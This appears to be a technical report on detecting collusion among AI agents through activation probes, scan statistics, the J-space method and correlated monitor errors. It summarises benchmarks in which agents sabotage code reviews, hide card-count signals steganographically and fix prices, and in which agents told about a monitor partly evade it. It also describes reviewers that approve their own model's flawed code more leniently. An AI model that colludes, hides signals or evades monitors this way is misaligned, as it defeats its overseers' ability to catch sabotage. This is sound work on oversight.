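The computation behind R1's approval may differ depending on whether R1 examined the change. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An operator who runs the model can record these activations and look for signs of collusion that don't appear in the agents' messages.

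### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Rose and colleagues make theirs in four steps.

1. They run groups of agents, give some of them secret instructions to collude, and label each agent as a colluder or as honest.
2. They record the activations at the last token of each agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model.
3. They rescale each activation so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
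4. They fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates colluders from honest agents as well as possible.

An agent's score is the weighted sum of its activations. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If R1's activations are 2 and 1.5, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4. If R2's are −0.5 and 0.5, its score is 0.1, so R1 looks more like the colluders in the training data. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have thousands of activations per layer.

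A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples. If the colluders in those examples also write longer messages, the probe may detect message length rather than collusion.

### Combining the agents' scores

Because collusion involves at least two agents, the monitor has to combine several scores into one alarm for the group. Rose and colleagues compare five rules for doing this in groups of four agents.

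| Rule | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | the highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | a second classifier's result from the average, range and variance of the scores, and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | a second classifier's result from all four agents' activations, arranged in order of score |
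| Activation Alignment | the average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents |

Deception Split works only if the operator knows how many agents collude. A scan statistic avoids this. Statisticians developed the method to find unusual clusters on maps, and Mohsin and Rahman adapted it to agents in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. For every possible group of suspects, it computes

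S = (average score inside the group − average score outside it) / √(1/a + 1/b)

where a is the number of agents inside the group and b the number outside. The division is needed because the average of one or two scores varies more by chance than the average of several.

Suppose five of the company's agents have scores of 2.6 (W2), 2.2 (R1), 0.4 (R2), 0.1 (W1) and −0.3 (W3). They can form 30 groups that leave at least one agent out, but for each group size, the group with the highest S consists of the highest-scoring agents. The monitor therefore needs to check only four groups, one of each size.

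| Suspects | Average inside | Average outside | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| W2, R1 | 2.40 | 0.07 | 2.56 |
| W2, R1, R2 | 1.73 | −0.10 | 2.01 |
| W2, R1, R2, W1 | 1.33 | −0.30 | 1.45 |

The monitor names W2 and R1, and raises an alarm if 2.56 is above its threshold. If R2 had scored 2.1, the group of three would have had the highest value, 2.63. For all ten of the company's agents, the monitor would need nine checks instead of 1,022. The statistic compares suspects with the other agents, so it can't detect a plot that raises every agent's score equally.

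### What NARCBench found

NARCBench has three tiers. In Core, four agents discuss a decision and vote on it, and in half the runs two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option. Core's 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine and finance. Transfer contains six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews and manipulating share prices, with 72 runs. Stego is a card game with 40 runs. Rose and colleagues train a separate probe for each model on Core and apply it unchanged to the other tiers. The probes' AUROC figures depend heavily on the rule for combining scores.

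| Model | Core, best rule | Transfer, best and worst rule | Stego, best and worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 and 0.48 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 and 0.73 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 and 0.58 | 1.00 and 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 and 0.56 | 0.99 and 0.40 |

The blackjack game is the best argument for probes. A blackjack player who counts the cards dealt can tell when the remaining ones are favourable. In this game, two agents agree on a code in private, then play alongside two honest players. One colluder counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and the other adjusts its bets accordingly. Claude models that read the transcripts couldn't tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of this kind of code. With examples from Core, the tier used to train the probes, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the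 20 collusive games.

The table makes the probes look better than they would be in practice, because an operator has to choose a rule before knowing which will work best. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment was nearly perfect at the card game, while Deception Split did worse than guessing. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents and two to four colluders, the rules' average AUROC on Transfer ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 on Qwen3-32B, although collusion in the card game remained easy to detect.

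A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when its false-alarm rate is kept low. On the Transfer tier, the best rule caught 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published tests across the models and got 17% to 23%. Both results are rough because the tier has at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm already puts the rate above 1%.

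### AcMAS

AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues introduce in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), flags an agent when its activations drift from those of normal agents. It is meant to detect agents that an attacker has corrupted with a harmful system prompt or an injected message. Most earlier defences assume that the attack's wording is openly malicious and that a diagram of which agents write to each other captures how the attack spreads. *When Agents Go Rogue* argues that real attacks are becoming subtler and that such diagrams work badly when agents act at different times, as they often do.

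AcMAS also corrects a flagged agent's activations instead of shutting the agent out. Under two defences that isolate suspects, agents completed on average only 83% and 78% of tasks, because they depended on the isolated agent's work. Xu and colleagues report near-perfect completion with AcMAS. But drift in an agent's activations shows only that its internal state has become unusual, and an honest agent with an unusual job may drift too.

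### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse it

In the tests of both NARCBench and AcMAS, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a monitor could score perfectly by detecting the instruction alone. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman published a benchmark designed to separate the instruction from the decision to follow it.

The main task reuses NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios. Groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, hold four rounds of public discussion and then vote between two options. One is fair, and the other is the target that colluders are supposed to push through. At some point in the first three rounds, the colluders receive a private brief, and if there are at least two, they also get a private channel. An attempt succeeded if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 of 1,000 attempts.

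The second task resembles the company's situation. A review board decides whether to accept a code change that contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. Colluders have a private motive for approving the change and a cover story that sounds like sensible engineering. Of 504 attempts, 316 succeeded.

The benchmark also includes agents that resemble colluders in some respect.

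| Type of committee episode | What the selected agents receive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers | the colluders' brief and invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Honest coordinators | a private brief with an honest purpose, and a private channel | 600 |
| Open preference | a reason to favour the target, which they should disclose | 150 |
| Cost pressure | nothing private, but the chair publicly favours the target | 150 |
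| Ordinary honest groups | nothing extra | 700 |
| Free choice | the colluders' brief and invitation, plus a note that the decision is theirs | 900 |

The 1,900 episodes of the first five types count as honest, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows 19 false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman worded each instruction in five ways and tested every probe on scenarios and wordings it had not been trained on. They added the look-alikes because the first version of the benchmark was too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on that version, but it also flagged every agent that had received the brief and had nobody to collude with.

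### When the vote gives the answer away

An episode counts as successful collusion only if the colluders voted for the target. A monitor with access to the votes can therefore find most successful cases by flagging any episode where somebody voted for the target. This rule uses no model and reaches an AUROC of 0.990. NARCBench's Core tier also scores episodes after the vote.

The rule has no data to use before the vote, so it catches no attempts then. Two language models that judged the public conversation each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt, successful or not, before anyone votes. An operator would want an alarm then anyway, while there is still time to stop the decision.

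The leak is less useful in code review, where honest boards sometimes approve a flawed change. The vote rule still ranks episodes well, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it catches only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### When the probe detects the instruction

A probe trained with NARCBench's published recipe did no better than guessing at telling colluders from agents that refused to collude, with an AUROC of 0.46. Its AUROC for telling colluders from honest coordinators was 0.60. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 6% of collusion attempts.

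AcMAS failed in the same way. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step, which compares an agent's activations with the average of 100 normal messages. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary honest agents. They had registered the prediction beforehand, so they are less likely to have adjusted the test to get this result. The original AcMAS might do somewhat better.

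Even the comparison with ordinary honest agents is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier given only an agent's message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, without any text or activations, reached an AUROC of 0.883 on this comparison. The same classifier scored 0.542 on the comparison with refusers.

One remedy is to include refusers and other look-alikes among the honest training examples. The resulting probe, called the strengthened probe here, told colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a refuser's prompt contains the note about its decision, which a colluder's prompt lacks, so the probe could separate the two by detecting the brief and the absence of the note.

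To test for this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief, the note and the private messages from the context, then recorded the activations for the same public messages again. The strengthened probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Repeated tests gave 0.75 for code review, 0.77 for Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for Mistral-Small-24B. The brief therefore carries most but not all of the signal. Part of the drop may also come from testing the probe on contexts unlike any in its training data.

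The strengthened probe also flagged 59% of episodes in which the colluders ignored the brief, neither making a private deal nor voting for the target. It flagged 90% of episodes in which they acted on the brief and 5% of episodes with refusers.

This also explains why the scan statistic performed so well with the same probe. It identified exactly the right agents before the vote, however many there were, but those were the agents that had received the brief. A live version of the alarm usually went off in the round when the brief arrived. For deciding whether to raise an alarm at all, the scan had lower recall than taking the highest score (76% against 86%).

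A probe that detects secret instructions is still useful, because it could reveal an instruction that an attacker has slipped into W2's input and that the company may not know about. But the probe will also raise an alarm if W2 reads the instruction and ignores it, so an alarm is a reason to search W2's inputs, not proof that W2 did anything wrong.

### What text monitors had to work with

Probes appeared to detect collusion far better than monitors that read the public messages, though much of the gap reflects differences in the information each had access to. At a 1% false-alarm rate before the vote, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, a small language model trained for the task caught 18%, and the two language-model judges caught 10% and 25%, compared with 86% for the strengthened probe.

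In 57% of committee attempts and 52% of code review attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how much collusion a text monitor could have detected, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the position that each message supported. Its labels matched the majority label from three people on 97% of a 60-message sample. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of committee attempts and 36% of code review attempts.

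Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as an upper limit for text monitors, but one of their own judges caught 25%, so it can't be a strict limit. An agent's tone and hedging probably contain some evidence of collusion that its stated position doesn't.

Attempts in which no colluder publicly argued for the target usually failed. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts, which works out to a success rate of about 14%, compared with about 78% when some colluder did argue for the target. A committee member has to persuade others, so staying silent makes success less likely. But in the company's system one approval is enough, so R1 can let W2's bad code through without persuading anybody.

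### Probes trained on free choices

In the free-choice episodes, every selected agent has the same brief, so the brief can't be used to predict which agents will join. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe to distinguish joiners from refusers, using only the 674 joiners that both agreed in private and voted for the target.

| Test | Strengthened probe | Free-choice probe |
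|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers, with the brief | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, colluders against refusers, brief removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, agents that joined against agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Recall before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 19% |

The free-choice probe keeps more of its accuracy without the brief, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision itself. However, the probe works poorly as an alarm. Mohsin and Rahman raised its recall to 45% by adding several kinds of honest agents to its training data, but the score of 0.73 came from a different version. They also did not preregister the retrained versions, so the 45% needs confirmation.

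Adding more examples of joiners didn't help. The remaining false alarms came mostly from honest coordinators, because the probe partly responds to an agent agreeing to something in private. This would be a nuisance for the company, whose reviewers might have good reasons to discuss a security hole privately before anyone announces it.

### A goal in the weights

An agent can also acquire a harmful goal through training, with no instruction in its context. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned (trained a little further) one version of Qwen3-14B on replies from colluders, with the brief removed from the examples, and another on replies from honest coordinators. They then gave every agent the same honest prompt. The version trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other never did.

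The strengthened probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data contained no fine-tuned agents. The free-choice probe reached 0.928. On messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, the probes still scored 0.991 and 0.891, respectively. The strengthened probe therefore responds to more than a written instruction.

However, its alarm threshold, which had given 1% false alarms before, gave many more here. It flagged every group with the harmful goal, but also 21% of groups trained on honest replies and 28% of groups with no extra training. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the harmful groups. An operator could reset the threshold using examples of the fine-tuned agents' work that it knows to be honest, if it has any.

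The test covered ten scenarios and one fine-tuned version of each kind. The probes may also respond to some other trace that the colluders' writing style left in the weights. In a separate experiment, Mohsin and Rahman removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, and the success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, so the probe may respond more to an agent's harmful goal than to its decision to act on that goal.

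### Uninstructed collusion and evasion

W2 and R1 are a harder case than any agent in these benchmarks because nobody told them to collude. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work for ten rounds. A software bug cut the agents' messages so short that neither could check the other's work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by accepting the work anyway. Three of the five rules did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues can't say whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly, and the company faces the same question with R1.

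Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published episodes from a similar study, where it scored 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In a case like that, the company would learn more by reading the messages than by using an expensive probe.

Agents that know about a probe can also evade it to some extent. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was watching their internal states, the strengthened probe's recall fell from 87% to 71% at the original threshold. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, recall fell to 55%. False alarms nearly vanished too, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. These agents had only a written warning, and an agent trained to defeat the probe might evade it better. Nobody has tested such an agent on this benchmark.

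### The J-space method

A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, so it may miss tactics its designers never thought of. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a detector that needs no labels. It uses a technique by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that translates activations from the middle of a model into a weighted list of words the model is disposed to use. The "J" comes from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation affects the final layer. The J-space is the set of internal states that can be described with a short weighted list of words.

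J-PACT looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. For each word, it takes the square root of the product of the two agents' shares, then subtracts the average result for pairs that combine one of them with an outsider. Suppose "mislead" makes up 9% of W2's list, 4% of R1's, and 1% of the lists of two other agents:

W2 with R1: √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06

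W2 with either outsider: √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03

R1 with either outsider: √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02

The four pairings with outsiders average 0.025, so "mislead" adds 0.035 to the suspicion score for W2 and R1. If "code" makes up 20% of all four lists, every pairing gives 0.2 and the word adds nothing. J-PACT averages these contributions over words, layers and rounds, then gives the whole group the score of its highest-scoring pair.

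| Average AUROC over four models | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes, trained with labels | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT, no labels | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

J-PACT fails on Transfer because it assumes that honest agents have the same job, so that only collusion gives two of them something special in common. In Transfer, agents have different roles, and honest ones can share concepts because of their work. Each agent also speaks only once, whereas on Core the AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. The company's suspects are a writer and a reviewer, so the assumption fails for them too. J-PACT also can't compare W2 with R3, because they run on different models and have no common J-space.

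In groups of four, J-PACT can't tell the colluding pair from the other two agents, since each pair is the other's comparison group. On Core, it divided the agents correctly in 99% of the runs it flagged.

Molinari and Bettineschi didn't test J-PACT on agents that were told to collude but refused. All their colluders had instructions to collude, and none of their honest agents did. Two agents that have read the same secret brief could share words such as "mislead" even if both then refuse. Until someone runs that test, J-PACT's score on Core may be another measure of which agents received the instruction.

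The lists of words have the same weakness. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse near the top of their lists before they replied, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words partly because they were common among these colluders, which exaggerates the gap. The words for remorse include "apologize" and "regret", and models often start a refusal with such words.

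Their evidence from the card game is stronger. When they swapped the activations for "HOT" with those for "Negative" inside the agent receiving the signal, it misread 57% of unfavourable counts as favourable, up from 2%. Swapping the activations for random words had no such effect. The receiving agent therefore uses these internal concepts to decode the hidden signal, at least on this one model.

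### Who can see the activations

All these methods require access to a model's internals while it runs. *Detecting Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a plain-language account of NARCBench, limits its claim to cases where that access is available. The company has that access if it runs Model A on its own computers, which it can do if the developer has released the weights. If the company rents Model A over the internet, it normally receives only the text the model produces.

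Even with Model A's weights, the company can't read the internal activations of the four agents from outside firms. It could read both the writer's and the reviewer's activations in only eight of the 24 possible pairings. It could miss collusion between W5 and R3 entirely, and if W2 colluded with R4, it would have activations from only one of them.

The provider of a closed model can run probes on it, and the company could ask for the scores in its contract. The company would then rely on the provider to be honest and to know which conversations belong to the same group of agents. Scores from different models wouldn't be directly comparable, because each model needs its own probe and threshold. If a supplier replaced the model behind an agent, the old probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless.

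## What monitoring cannot settle when agents share a model

W2 and R1 both run on Model A. Agents on the same model often make the same choices without any agreement, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of collusion. If the company's monitor also runs on Model A, it may miss the same bad changes that R1 misses.

### Agents that act alike without an agreement

The earlier calculation gave an honest pair a probability of only 0.0036 of approving 18 or more of 20 changes. It assumed that every honest pair approves 60% of changes. Suppose instead that honest agents on Model A approve each other's changes 80% of the time, because code written by one instance tends to look right to another. The probability is then

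190 × 0.8^18 × 0.2^2 + 20 × 0.8^19 × 0.2 + 0.8^20 = 0.21

One honest pair in five would look this suspicious, even before any correction for the number of pairs.

More reviews would help, but slowly. Suppose colluders approve 90% of each other's changes, and the company wants an 80% chance of catching them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It would need about 14 reviews if honest pairs approve 60% of changes, and about 90 reviews if they approve 80%.

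A likelihood ratio shows the same loss for a single piece of evidence. It divides the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under another. Suppose W2 leaves out an unusual security test and R1 doesn't ask for it. Suppose also that honest agents on different models make this pair of choices 5% of the time, honest agents on the same model 60% of the time, and colluders 95%.

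| | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the agents are honest | 5% | 60% |
| Probability if they collude | 95% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 1.6 |
| Chance of collusion afterwards, if it was 2% before | 28% | 3% |

Five such choices, if they were independent, would together give a ratio of only about 10 for the same-model pair, less than one choice gives for agents on different models. A mismatch is more informative than a match. If R1 does ask for the missing test, the ratio is 8 to 1 against collusion, because honest agents on the same model differ 40% of the time and colluders differ 5% of the time.

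These percentages are invented, but real models do agree more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it counts only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will often agree because both are right. On the first leaderboard, where questions usually had ten choices, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. The models answered separately, so messages between them could not explain the agreement.

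### Joint action without messages

Agents can also cause harm together without using a communication channel that a monitor could find. The best-studied case is pricing agents, which can arrive at high prices without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that harmless-looking phrases in the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose above the competitive level.

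Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that aimed for long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Like the two sellers in the earlier example, they did not need to message each other, so an operator searching for messages would find nothing.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not settle the question either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. They measured separately whether each model's written reasoning matched its pricing and whether the model reported its intent accurately. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intent, so a reader could have caught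 it. The subtitle's claim that this kind of monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is therefore too strong. Lee and Park conclude more cautiously that it can't serve as the only safeguard.

The same applies to a security hole that W2 and R1 both overlook because they share a model. They made no arrangement to overlook it, so even a complete log will not contain one.

### Three monitors that miss the same cases

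The company could add monitors to catch what R1 misses. Suppose it has three, and each misses 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same change with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a kind of flaw that Model A doesn't recognise. All three monitors miss those 8% of changes. On the other 92%, each has to miss about 2.2% to bring its total to 10%, so the joint rate is

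0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022^3 = 0.08

or about 8%. Out of 1,000 bad changes, 80 get past all three monitors instead of one. Three more monitors on Model A would still leave about 80.

Testing each monitor alone can't reveal this, since every monitor has the same 10% miss rate in both cases. The company has to compare which changes the monitors miss.

### The effective number of opinions

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n monitors each make errors with variance v, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of their total error contains n terms of v, one for each monitor, and n(n − 1) terms of ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average error:

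v/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SLMJury* (2026) uses this formula to explain why panels of small models gain so little from voting. The average of m independent monitors would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, five monitors count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent monitors. A hundred would count as 1.66, and no number could count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.67. The three monitors that share 8 points of their misses have a correlation of 0.78 and count as about 1.2.

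Researchers have measured these correlations in panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on judges that checked labels for e-commerce data.

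| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, several families and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

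In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 29 of them. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous enough to divide people too. But when Kohli allowed for the difficulty of the items, most of the shortfall from independence remained.

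Hossain and colleagues stress that the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. On one of their datasets, the three frontier models had a higher majority accuracy than the mixed panel of eleven (93.3% versus 91.5%), despite a lower effective number (1.4 versus 3.8). The average correlation can also hide errors that a small group of judges shares. In some of their tests, such errors made majority decisions less reliable even as the average correlation fell.

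Majority votes often fail to beat one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote couldn't recover the right one.

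None of these tests involved collusion. A monitor's errors on W2's code could be more or less correlated than errors on sentences or legal questions, so the company has to measure the correlation on its own work.

### Models from different developers

Buying monitors from another developer helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an average error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among frontier models on one dataset, where the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

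Accuracy seems to explain part of this. Kim and colleagues estimated how much different features of a pair of models raised their agreement on wrong answers. On one leaderboard, having the same developer added 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and having the same base architecture added 8. Choosing the most accurate model from each of several developers may therefore produce a panel of models that make very similar errors.

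Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. A weaker model could therefore be a useful second monitor even though it makes more mistakes, as long as it can raise an alarm by itself. In a majority vote, two strong monitors that miss the same problem would outvote it.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

A monitor could also recognise a flaw in general but judge it leniently when its own model wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested this with ten models that rated code changes and agents' actions. It compared ratings of the same action in a new conversation, where the action appeared as something the user had supplied, and in an ongoing one, where it was part of the model's own earlier output.

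The models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own. In the test of code correctness, ratings in a new conversation separated working changes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. That fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply, and to 0.92 when it rated the code in its next reply. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a change that followed a planted instruction to write unsafe code when the change appeared as its own. More reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

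Merely stating that the model had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The model was lenient mainly when the code appeared in its own part of the conversation. The company can therefore avoid most of this leniency by having R1 review every change in a new conversation and never letting W1 approve its own work at the end of a job. It also has to test monitors the way it will use them. A model that rated another model's code within its own conversation still had an AUROC of 0.99, so a test using another model's code would have missed the problem.

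A new conversation doesn't remove every form of favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared models' verdicts with reference judgments and found that two reasoning models, like ordinary ones, rated their own responses too highly. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. A judge overrates a model whenever both accept the same wrong answer, even if the judge has no loyalty to that model. R1 can review W2's code in a new conversation and still approve a flaw that Model A doesn't detect.

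Khullar and colleagues conclude that their monitors' leniency had the same effect as collusion, although the models were very unlikely to be scheming. This bears directly on W2 and R1. A reviewer that is lenient toward its own model's work should be replaced, but its leniency doesn't prove that the agents agreed to collude.

### When monitors read the same evidence

A shared model may matter less than shared evidence when somebody is trying to deceive the monitors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied twelve monitors that decide whether an AI agent may pay an invoice. Each monitor combined one of four small models with one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the company's accounting record or the vendor's website. Zanolini fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested the monitors on 6,560 cases, most of which contained false evidence or text meant to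 sway the monitors' decisions.

Monitors that read the same record tended to fail together. The rank correlation between sharing a record and failing jointly was 0.70, compared with 0.01 for sharing a model. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved worked through one of the records and fooled only the monitors that read it. Three copies of one model reading three records therefore gave better protection against fraud than three different models reading the same record.

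The same held for much stronger models. In a later comparison that Zanolini hadn't registered in advance, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 cases. Each was wrong exactly when the record it had read was forged, so their shared errors here came from reading the same false record.

Zanolini therefore proposes counting records instead of votes, so that a payment goes through only if monitors that read at least two different records approve it. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule based on votes, and both approved about 0.1% of frauds. But the rule failed badly under one attack, which made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments. The two that still approved had both read the invoice, so the rule blocked these payments. A forged invoice could have produced the same two approvals for a fraud,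 so no voting rule could approve the correct payments without also approving such a fraud. Adding an ordinary program that compares account numbers and amounts solved this for the attacks in the study, because persuasive text doesn't affect such a program.

The experiment has three limits as evidence about code review. It used invented payments, each of which could be checked against records with a clear right answer. The twelve monitors made few errors without an attack, so the experiment is a weak test of the flaws that Model A overlooks by itself. Zanolini has not yet tested code changes and lists them as a next step. The company could still follow the principle by having one monitor read the code, another the test results and a third the specification, with an ordinary program to confirm that the required tests ran.

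### Baselines from isolated instances

The company can replace the assumed 80% with a measurement by giving W2's last 200 changes to fresh instances of Model A. These instances should have R1's instructions and tools, but no memory of W2 and no way to contact it. The company should first remove W2's comments, since a fresh instance might also respond to the suspicious phrase.

If these isolated reviewers approve 160 of the 200 changes, the estimated honest rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. Across that interval, the probability of 18 or more approvals out of 20 ranges from 0.08 to 0.46, so R1's record is unremarkable. If the isolated reviewers had approved only 120, the original suspicion would remain.

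The comparison is useful only if fresh instances behave differently from colluders. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports cases where they did and cases where they did not. In the main experiment, two agents running on the same model repeatedly checked each other's work. A rule forbade them to accept work without the partner's complete log, but the log was always too long for their short messages. Rewards usually favoured accepting anyway. Once both agents in a pair had accepted in two rounds, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it with one condition changed. The experiment used 15 such histories for each of three models.

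Fresh agents without the reward followed the rule and rejected each other's work, so any later acceptance had to come from the pair's history. When the reward stopped without notice, pairs with their memory intact still accepted each other's work in 78% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model, while pairs whose memory Cahyono had wiped never did. Two pilot experiments with markets gave no usable result because even fresh agents didn't behave competitively in them.

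An isolated baseline also can't expose a harmful habit that Model A acquired in training. Every fresh instance would have the same habit, so the company would measure it as normal. To detect it, the company needs to test reviewers on changes with known flaws, where it can check whether a review was right and not just typical.

### Replays with the channel cut

The replay suggested earlier, in which R1 reviews a change with and without W2's phrase, is more convincing when repeated over many changes. Suppose the company runs it on 20 changes, each time from R1's state before the original review. Removing the phrase turns an approval into a rejection in eight cases, does the reverse in one, and leaves the decision the same in eleven. If the phrase had no effect, each of the nine reversals would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least eight going from approval to rejection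 would be 10/512, or about 2%.

To do this, the company has to save R1's full context, memory and exact model version at each review, because it can't recreate them later.

Deleting two agents' messages may not end an arrangement between them. Cahyono deleted all past chat from some pairs' memories after the reward had stopped. Joint acceptance fell to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose agents still had their private notes and the reasons for earlier verdicts. An investigator who deleted only the chat would have wrongly cleared every DeepSeek pair. A better replay starts before the two agents first met, or removes all memory of their dealings.

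If the replay still changes nothing, the company can rule out that message as the cause, but the bad approvals remain. Agents that act alike because they share weights will pass every test of this kind.

### Replacing an agent with another model

The company can separate some of the explanations by testing two replacements for R1: a fresh instance of Model A and a reviewer on Model B. The table shows what should happen to the approval rate for W2's bad changes, assuming that Model B doesn't have the same weakness.

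| Replacement for R1 | W2 and R1 had an arrangement | Model A overlooks the flaw | Model A acquired a harmful habit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance of Model A | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Reviewer on Model B | falls | falls | falls |

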